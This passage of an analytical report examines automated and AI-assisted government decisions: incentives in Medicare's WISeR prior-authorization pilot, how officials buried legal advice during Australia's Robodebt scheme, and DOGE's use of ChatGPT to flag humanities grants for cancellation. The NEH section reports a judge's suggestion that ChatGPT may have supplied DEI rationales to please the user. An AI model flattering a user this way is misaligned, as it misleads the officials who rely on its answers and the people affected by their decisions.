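4. It multiplies that by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score.

Contractors earn nothing for approvals. They also earn nothing for a refusal if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or an appeal succeeds, and CMS takes back any money it has already paid them for that refusal.

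In a hypothetical example, Medicare pays an average of $10,000 for a procedure and denied 10% of claims for it in 2025. Each refusal that stands earns a company $2,250 at full quality. A careful company and a careless one each receive 100 requests, 20 of which do not meet Medicare's criteria. The careful company refuses only those 20. The careless one also refuses 20 valid requests, and doctors get 12 of these refusals reversed but give up on the other eight.

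| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 0 | 8 |
| Quality multiplier | 100% | 90% |
| Payment | $45,000 | $56,700 |

The careless company earns 26% more despite getting the lowest quality multiplier. It would still earn slightly more if doctors reversed 17 of its 20 mistakes, before counting the cost of handling the resubmissions. The formula therefore rewards wrong refusals that nobody successfully challenges. It also counts the full average cost as saved, even if Medicare then pays for a different treatment for the patient.

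### What CMS does to counter the incentive

The example leaves out that CMS says it may end its agreement with a company that is often inaccurate. Companies also bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions and receive at most one payment per patient, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time.

The quality score reflects the speed and accuracy of a company's decisions and the experience of doctors and patients. EFF points out that a low score costs a company only 5% to 10% of its payments. Audits could do more, because an auditor can find wrong refusals that nobody appealed. A CMS reporting guide that EFF obtained describes such audits, but their results do not seem to be public.

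CMS also planned to start exempting reliable doctors from the reviews in July 2026. A doctor who has made at least 10 requests and had at least 90% approved can skip the reviews for a year or more. The companies earn nothing from exempt doctors, which gives them a reason to raise the 90% threshold, but CMS does not let them change it.

### Results so far

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to EFF. These figures do not show how many refusals were wrong. Some requests may have been for treatment that patients did not need, and doctors new to the process probably sent incomplete forms.

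The delays are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It had learned that Zyter had not sent any decision letters. It questioned Virtix about blank letters and its pattern of denials. Innovaccer's online portal was still not working a month after it was due, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. But a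 doctor who never receives a refusal letter may not know to resubmit.

Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS refused to postpone, so the company said it would approve every request until the software was ready. This fallback was fairly safe for patients, but Ohio doctors still complained of long waits in March, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number. The regional contractor's system has to create that number, so some delays probably came from connecting the companies to Medicare's older computer systems rather than from the AI.

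Doctors reported patients crying in pain while they waited. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Even so, a long wait for pain treatment is itself a harm.

Much of this information is public only because EFF sued CMS in federal court in California in March, after requesting the records in January (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). CMS has since released about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September and more than 800 that Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. In the lawsuit, EFF seeks records and does not ask the court to stop WISeR.

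No published figures seem to exist yet on how many refusals doctors and patients have overturned, how accurate the AI tools are or how much each company has earned. Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for comprehensive data in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026). CMS could not have had payment figures before late July, because it waits at least 120 days after each quarter to calculate them. It should now have the first-quarter figures and a count of the refusals that doctors reversed by resubmitting.

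### The case for the reviews

CMS argues that paying a fee for each service encourages unnecessary treatment, and it chose 13 services that it considers vulnerable to waste or fraud. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted, but that figure covers the whole health system and does not show how often these services are unnecessary. The basic concern is still reasonable, because doctors have a financial incentive to treat, just as the companies have one to refuse. An unnecessary operation also wastes money and puts the patient at risk.

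WISeR also leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged. If a company applies them correctly, a patient loses only treatment that Medicare was never supposed to cover. Under the old system, regional contractors checked few claims by hand, so Medicare probably paid for a good deal of treatment that did not meet its criteria.

WISeR requires a clinician to review medical refusals, which is a stronger safeguard than any in Michigan's automated fraud system. How well it works depends on the conditions of the review. The clinicians have three days for most cases, and their employer loses money when they overrule a recommended refusal. Publishing how often they overrule these recommendations, and how often auditors agree with the clinicians, would help show whether the review is meaningful.

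### Congress and the missing report

CMS launched WISeR through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Four Democratic senators asked GAO, Congress's audit office, whether the notice counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect and gives Congress a fast way to reject them.

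The health department, which includes CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance and did not change what Medicare covers. GAO disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It found that WISeR effectively transfers the power to decide these claims from the regional contractors to the companies. The companies' use of AI and the way CMS pays them could also change which claims succeed, even though the criteria stay the same. Doctors in the six states have little choice about taking part, since they must either seek approval first or have their claims reviewed afterwards. GAO did not find that the companies were refusing too many claims, and said it was unclear how WISeR would affect decisions in practice.

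The finding did not stop WISeR, but it allowed a vote on repeal. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up the repeal resolution, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try again to bar the money in the next spending law.

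CMS could have sent the notice to Congress on time with little effort, since the law requires only a copy, a short statement and the planned start date. Congress could then have voted before the first patients had to wait.

### Do the federal AI rules apply?

M-25-21, the White House memo on high-impact AI, covers contractors' tools as well as an agency's own. If a contractor's software is a principal basis for its refusals, the memo's testing and assessment requirements should have applied before the launch, even though clinicians review the refusals.

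CMS might argue that WISeR falls under the memo's exemption for limited pilots, but a six-year program in six states would be hard to call limited. The participant guide covers data security in detail but does not mention the memo. The companies' separate agreements with CMS may contain more about testing, and an inventory entry could show how the department classifies each tool.

Even if the memo applies, patients probably cannot enforce it. They may have a better chance with a due process claim, because the judge in the Michigan case accepted that contractors working closely with an agency could be state actors.

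### Did rules push these decisions to contractors?

Private companies were already making most of these decisions, because the regional contractors that process Medicare claims are health insurers. WISeR moved the decisions to other companies, which are paid differently.

CMS says it uses contractors for their expertise. In its launch announcement, CMS (2025) said it wanted to work with companies that specialise in the technology to test a better and faster process. It thinks AI has helped to reduce waste in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, and it looked for firms that had done similar work there. None of these reasons involves avoiding the rules that apply to government staff.

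CMS can waive legal requirements for experiments, and it used that power to set aside provisions that could be read as limiting who may carry out prior authorization. Without the waiver, those provisions might have kept the work with the regional contractors instead of letting the companies do it.

The critics' case is slightly stronger on procurement rules. CMS chose the companies through applications to join an experiment, and its notice describes paying them a share of savings as a replacement for the traditional approach to buying services. This may have let CMS avoid some of the usual purchasing rules, but there is no direct evidence that CMS intended that. Such evidence might be in the internal plan of June 2025, which has a section on WISeR's legal framework.

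## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the officials who doubted it

Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts, many of which they did not owe. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and, like Michigan's fraud software, estimated people's pay by spreading their earnings evenly over time. In November 2014, before the scheme began, the government's own lawyers advised that this method might not comply with the law.

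The Department of Human Services designed the scheme and ran Centrelink, which pays benefits. The Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and legislation.

### How an average became a debt

Benefits in Australia generally depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink. The scheme took people's yearly pay from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with the income they had reported, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. If the average was higher, the scheme treated the person as having under-reported.

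For example, a café worker might earn A$13,000 from July to December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those months, but averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights makes it seem that she earned A$500 in each. The table uses a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

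| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | A$350 |

Under the scheme, Centrelink calculates that it overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$2,600, though she owes nothing. The average also understates her pay from July to December, but this doesn't cancel the error because she received no benefits then. Someone with the same pay every fortnight would get the right result, so the mistakes mainly affected people with casual or seasonal work.

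Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure does not show how large the differences were.

Averaging was sometimes lawful, and staff had occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her pay was regular. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that Centrelink had also used its legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements for people. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find these records themselves, sometimes from as far back as 2010–11. If they couldn't, or if the letter never reached them, Centrelink used the average.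 The café worker would have to prove that she had earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps with payslips from a café that had since closed.

A briefing for the minister in early 2015 listed this transfer of responsibility among the proposal's features. The proposal covered 866,857 people, with estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion, according to James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*. Much of the saving presumably depended on the transfer, because collecting payslips takes staff time.

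### How the department set aside the legal advice

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch, which was under pressure to check more people. The two officials most involved were not lawyers. In June 2014 the branch wrote that legislation was no barrier, but the section of the Social Security Act it cited allows averaging only in specific circumstances.

Social Services asked its own lawyers, who replied in November that debts calculated this way might be inconsistent with the legislation. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone gave Human Services this advice at the time.

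In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". All three officials involved in Human Services' reply later accepted that it had not sensibly addressed the legal point. Withnell then removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from the draft briefing, as well as the reference to needing new legislation. After further exchanges, the minister, Scott Morrison, approved a version that did not make it obvious that the scheme needed a new law because of averaging.

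A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 after considering a proposal that did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately tried to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that he had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the departments prepared the submission. On either account, the advice failed because the department that wanted the scheme controlled how others described it to ministers. The Royal Commission recommended circulating budget proposals with any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.

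### Warnings from staff

In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, raised concerns about a lack of testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Other staff said they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the Royal Commission he had raised concerns in 2017. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called the departmental legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get" (*Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'*, InDaily, 2023).

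Most of these warnings went to managers responsible for delivering the scheme, who could ignore them without giving a reason. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting front-line staff on new programmes and giving managers a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. That would make warnings harder to overlook, but the same managers would still decide what to do about them.

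### Losing at the tribunal without changing the scheme

A person who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Human Services did not appeal these rulings or apply their reasoning to other people's debts.

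The department could do this because a first-tier decision applied only to that case, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions. An appeal would have led to a public ruling from a higher tier, and a defeat there would have been much harder to ignore. By accepting each loss, the department gave up only that person's debt and kept collecting the rest. If the café worker had won, a colleague who lost her job the same day would probably never have heard about it.

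The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, and alerting senior officials to important cases. Publication seems more useful, because senior officials already had plenty of warnings, but other claimants and their lawyers could have used the earlier rulings.

### What the Ombudsman did not see

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative in early 2017. By then, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and Human Services had paused the online system to improve it.

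On 16 January Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, met the Ombudsman's staff and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. Her department later gave the Ombudsman that advice, along with a new opinion from 2017 and an explanation that Human Services had since changed how it planned to use averaging. The Royal Commission found that the explanation was false, and that the department had withheld the instructions to its lawyers, which would have revealed the falsehood. It also found that the 2017 opinion was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had come under pressure.

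In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. Averaging resumed in August. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

The Ombudsman's inquiry may have done more harm than no inquiry would have, because it gave the department an independent endorsement when public criticism was strongest. An investigator who depends on the agency under investigation for documents may not know what to ask for. In this case, it would have helped to ask for the instructions given to the lawyers as well as their opinions.

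Human Services also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with operational problems, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report. The online system worked so badly that the department brought in many short-term and agency workers to handle enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never reach its promised savings. If the 2014 advice had delayed Robodebt, the government would have saved money and spared the people it billed.

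### How litigation ended the scheme

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, who disputed a debt calculated by income averaging. The Department of Human Services reduced the debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken.

In September, while the case was pending, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November it agreed to a Federal Court order in *Amato v Commonwealth* declaring Amato's debt invalid, because the average alone could not establish that she owed anything. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into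 the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government statement, states that the court found the scheme unlawful. That is a fair summary, but the court never held a full trial because the government conceded.

The government later cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on the scheme's averaging and repaid what it had wrongly collected. This covered people who had never complained, whereas the early Arkansas order protected only the seven people who sued.

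A class action also sought compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The settlement averaged about A$260 per person before legal costs. After the Royal Commission exposed how much officials had known, the claimants tried to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. That was more than four times the original settlement, which suggests the claimants were in a much weaker position when they settled without having seen the internal documents.

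Litigation worked where the other checks failed, partly because the department could not decide the outcome alone. But five years passed between the first legal advice and the Amato order. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide during that time after receiving debt notices.

### Why protected officials stayed quiet

Civil service protections and conduct rules did not stop Robodebt. Career officials in Australia have considerable job security, and their code of conduct requires honesty, care and diligence. Since 2013 the Public Interest Disclosure Act has also protected them from reprisals for reporting illegal conduct.

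The Royal Commission blamed much of the failure on the atmosphere in the two departments. Ministers said publicly that they wanted savings. Officials knew how much those savings mattered and felt they should "just get it done", so concerns went unspoken or unheard. Holmes was struck by how far officials went to oblige ministers. She thought culture was set from the top, so a more robust public service would depend on the government of the day.

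A taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 people, some of whom said their workplaces treated criticism as an obstacle to the government's policy. It reported that senior managers known as "deliverers" got away with poor behaviour because they produced results, and that in a few cases managers had probably kept contentious information from the junior experts best able to judge it. Many of those investigated cited never having broken a rule in their careers as evidence that they had acted ethically, and few seemed to have asked whether the scheme was fair.

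Senior officials also said they had been too busy. One received an average of 4,000 emails a month, about 180 each working day. Junior staff sometimes sent up important warnings without marking them as important, then took the lack of a reply as approval. The taskforce reasonably did not accept workload as an excuse for neglecting legal risks, but an overloaded manager can miss a warning without meaning to suppress it.

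Job security addresses only one reason officials stay silent, the fear of dismissal. An official who objects can keep her job and still lose a promotion, interesting work or her manager's trust. She may also know too little to object if another department has the legal advice. The lawyer who wrote the 2017 opinion presumably had a secure job, but pressure still had an effect.

The protections may still have helped. Officials at Social Services gave correct and unwelcome advice in writing in 2014 and 2015, and they might have been less frank if a minister could easily have dismissed them. Nobody can test this, because there is no comparable scheme run by unprotected staff. The written advice also let later inquiries establish who had known what. Robodebt suggests that job security helps officials give honest advice but does not ensure that the advice reaches anyone willing to act on it. The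 United States has recently removed this security from some of its officials.

### What happened to the officials

The taskforce found that 12 people had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Of these breaches, 42 concerned a lack of care and diligence, 38 concerned failures to uphold the public service's values or reputation, 10 concerned honesty and integrity, and 7 concerned false or misleading information.

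Two of the 12 people, Kathryn Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, had led Human Services. The Australian Public Service Commission found 12 breaches by Campbell, and its commissioner found 13 by Leon. The New Daily (2024) reported that Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice, failing to respond adequately to whistleblower complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. The other ten people remain anonymous.

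Only four serving officials received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. The law allows no sanction against people who have left, although they must disclose a breach if asked when applying for government work in the next five years. The taskforce thought some of those who left might well have faced dismissal if they had stayed. Parliament had to change the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former department heads.

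The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the anti-corruption body. That body found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. The body did not refer Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors, because their key statements would be inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. An official in 2015 would therefore have had good reason to worry more about annoying her managers than about a penalty nine years later.

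### Reforms since the Royal Commission

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had proposed that each budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. These changes closely match the failures of 2015 and 2017. An official could still mislead colleagues, but no longer just by staying silent.

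The promised law on automated decisions has moved much more slowly. The Royal Commission recommended considering a common legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the automation works, and independent experts could examine its rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The government agreed to the framework in principle, according to Australian Public Law's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025), and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

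Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require risk assessments and explanations, and would generally ban automating decisions that need discretion, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill has little chance of passing without government support. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that month that the government had still not committed to any safeguards. This is compatible with the July announcement, which was only of a plan to develop a framework.

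Some smaller rules are already in place. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will examine any bill that lets a computer make discretionary decisions. But this check applies only when a department asks Parliament for new powers, which Human Services avoided doing. The Attorney-General's Department says that from 10 December 2026, bodies covered by the Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. This may help lawyers and journalists more than people who receive debt notices.

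### The AI policy and its transparency statements

The government's AI policy, introduced in August 2024 and revised in December 2025, requires most federal bodies, apart from defence and intelligence agencies, to publish a statement on how they use AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025 and found statements from 101, a compliance rate of 58%.

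The true rate may have been slightly higher, because they counted only documents whose titles clearly identified them as AI statements. They also searched just before the revision, so their results cannot show whether the new version improved compliance.

Pan and colleagues then sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by subject. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations and 92% mentioned monitoring, but only 74% discussed effects on the public and 41% defined AI. A single vague sentence on a subject was enough for a statement to count. The median statement was 498 words long and needed roughly a university education to read comfortably. OpenAI's GPT-5 model gave the statements an average of 1.55 out of 4 for plain language, though a researcher checked only ten of its ratings. Other government documents scored just 1.84, so the problem is probably how Australian departments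 write in general.

Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says in its statement that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. Pan and colleagues found little in the statements about how officials review a system's output or how often they intervene.

The larger gap is software that follows fixed rules, which agencies generally leave out of their statements because they do not count it as AI. Robodebt was software of this kind, dividing one number by 26 and comparing the result with another. A similar scheme today could run without appearing in any of the 101 statements, even if every agency followed the policy. The new privacy rule is more promising because it covers automated decisions more broadly, as Chaney's bill would.

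The bodies that failed to stop Robodebt may also have less time to find the next faulty scheme. The legal scholar Janina Boughey notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that large language models have greatly increased the work of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If chatbots make it easier to write an appeal, more people like the café worker may challenge their debts. But a tribunal with a long queue could decide fifty such appeals separately without anyone noticing that they have the same cause.

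## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT, and the job protections of US federal staff

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers, museums and archives, worth over $100 million in total. Two political appointees chose which grants to cancel, partly by asking ChatGPT about short project summaries, and overruled the acting head of the agency that had awarded them. Some senior staff did not know that the cancellations were happening, whereas in Australia, officials who doubted Robodebt mostly stayed silent or warned people who ignored them.

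The agency was the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which Congress created in 1965. The appointees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending. Judge McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, that the cancellations were unlawful. Her opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it shows in unusual detail how officials used a chatbot to make decisions.

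### The normal route to a grant

An application to the NEH normally goes first to a panel of experts. Staff then make a recommendation, and the National Council on the Humanities reviews it. The Council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints. By law, the chair must wait for the Council's recommendation before deciding, except on some small grants or when the Council takes too long. The chair can disagree with the Council, but chairs have followed it more than 90% of the time.

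The NEH rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancellations, when recipients had broken the terms of their grants. Recipients therefore planned around their grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, won $60,000 to write a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job, starting on 1 May 2025.

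### How ChatGPT's answers became reasons

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. For each grant awarded since January 2021, NEH staff rated the connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination. Career staff therefore helped to build the first list, but they also rated many grants as not applicable, which amounted to advice that Trump's orders gave no reason to cancel them.

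Fox and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for a link to DEI in grants that staff had rated not applicable:

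1. He took the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet.
2. He gave it to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters.
3. He copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings.
4. He sent the resulting lists to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons.

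Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that had promised an "inclusive" exhibition, for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

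McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Most research on history or culture has some connection with diversity, so an accurate answer to whether it relates "at all" will often be yes.

McDonald objected on 1 April, writing to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the stated reason showed no DEI component. In the same email he accepted that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's recommendation. On 31 March, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh admitted was only a tactic to speed things up.

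Fox sent most of the termination letters on 2 April, from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The standard letter cited the president's agenda and a new direction for the agency's money. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

The final lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel and only about 40 to keep, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had a DEI label. Roughly 400 others had no such label but were cancelled because the Biden administration had awarded them, so a grant had very little protection even if ChatGPT answered that it did not involve DEI.

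### Three grounds for the ruling

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant recipients sued in May 2025. McMahon ruled for them on three grounds, each enough on its own to make the cancellations unlawful.

The cancellations were *ultra vires*, because Congress gave authority over the grants to the NEH's chair and none to DOGE. Trump's own orders describe DOGE as an adviser to agency heads. Courts seldom accept this kind of claim, which requires showing that officials plainly exceeded their powers and that no other adequate route to review exists. McMahon had thought in 2025 that the claim would probably fail, but that was before the claimants obtained DOGE's emails and questioned Fox and Cavanaugh under oath. She concluded that McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf". She asked who had really decided, which is close to the British question of whether a human was meaningfully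 involved.

The cancellations also violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. When a government programme supports private people's speech, officials may not withdraw the money because they dislike an opinion, although the government can choose its own message and Congress can limit what a programme pays for. NEH grants support private speech, and under the agency's terms the resulting work does not necessarily represent its views. McMahon found that DOGE had punished some projects for seeming to favour DEI and others for their association with the Biden administration. The whaling museum had as good a claim as a project that really was about inclusion, because it did not matter whether the DEI label was right.

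Finally, the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government needs an extremely strong reason to classify people by race or religion, and a strong one to classify them by sex. Fox's search terms included several groups defined by these traits. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's only stated reason was that a project concerned one of them. Fox testified that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana, counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race". The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste, but McMahon replied that the race of the people in a history book is not a measure of either.

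### The claim the judge did not decide

The claimants also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, but McMahon did not rule on that argument. Such a claim is the most natural way to challenge careless use of AI, because the court must then examine the agency's reasoning.

The government argued that the case was in the wrong court. It said that a grant is a contract, and that contract claims for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reverse a decision. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court accepted versions of this argument for some grant cases. The Authors Guild conceded that these orders seemed to rule out its arbitrary-and-capricious claim for now. McMahon held that the other claims could stay in her court because they rested on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's powers,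 and did not ask her to enforce a contract.

| Ground | What decided it | What ChatGPT contributed |
|---|---|---|
| *Ultra vires* | DOGE chose the grants, though only the chair had authority over them | Very little |
| First Amendment | DOGE punished apparent support for DEI and links to the Biden administration | A written reason connecting each flagged project to DEI |
| Equal protection | DOGE used race, religion, sex and similar traits as criteria | Hundreds of reasons naming a protected group |
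| Arbitrary and capricious | Not decided | Would probably have been central |

### Did it matter that they used AI?

The government's lawyers suggested that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. She held that AI-generated classifications become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when an agency adopts them in its official actions.

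That principle could help people affected by other systems. An agency that adopts a vendor's biased scores would find it hard to blame the vendor, much as the police in *Bridges* could not rely on the manufacturer's secrecy. But other judges do not have to follow McMahon's ruling, because she is a trial judge.

On all three grounds, she would very likely have reached the same result if Fox had read the summaries and written the reasons himself. ChatGPT mattered mainly as evidence, because it left a sentence on each grant that the claimants' lawyers could confront Fox and McDonald with, whereas someone skimming a list might have left only ticks.

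The evidence was still hard to get. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used the messaging app Signal, which had automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the deletions, partly because the claimants could prove their case without the messages. Losing them might have changed the outcome of a closer case.

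ChatGPT probably saved less time than it seems. The spreadsheet of its answers covers about 1,160 grants. Two people could have read the summaries of all these grants in under a week, at three minutes each. Reading the full applications at an hour each would have taken one person almost seven months. Fox and Cavanaugh therefore saved most of the time by skipping the applications, which they could have done without AI.

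The White House rules on AI seem to have played no part. M-25-21, the current memo on high-impact AI, dates from 3 April 2025, the day after most of the letters, so the Biden administration's memo still applied. McMahon mentions neither memo. It is also unclear whether cancelling a research grant would have counted as a high-impact use. Even if it did, Fox would have had to regard his questions to ChatGPT as use of an AI system that needed an assessment, and few people think of a chatbot that way.

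### Thirteen months to a judgment

The judgment came 13 months after the letters and covers everyone who lost a grant in the mass cancellation, whether or not they sued. The government must withdraw the letters, notify all the recipients and not use the cancellations as a basis for spending the money elsewhere. But McMahon did not order it to pay anyone immediately, and recipients who want to enforce a right to payment may need a second lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims. Kadetsky's grant year had ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

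The federal appeals court in New York does not seem to have ruled on the case by early December 2026, but appeals elsewhere suggest where the judgment is most vulnerable. In August, another appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). The government made a jurisdictional argument central to its appeal over Harvard's funding (Harvard Magazine, 2026, *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*). If higher courts accept a broad version of that argument, it could threaten all three grounds for the judgment.

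The First Amendment ground also has a weakness. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that appeal judges in Chicago appeared sceptical that cutting an Illinois nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination. That case has different facts, and judges' questions at a hearing do not always predict the result.

### What a protected official could have done

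An official who refuses to cooperate can, in principle, stop an unlawful decision long before a judge sees it. US law gives career officials several protections that make this less risky:

- **Dismissal only for cause.** The agency normally has to give 30 days' written notice, state its reasons and consider a reply. It then has to show misconduct or poor performance.
- **An appeal.** The Merit Systems Protection Board can reinstate an official and award back pay.
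- **Whistleblower channels.** An official can report lawbreaking, gross waste or abuse of authority to the Office of Special Counsel, an inspector general or Congress. Managers may not retaliate.
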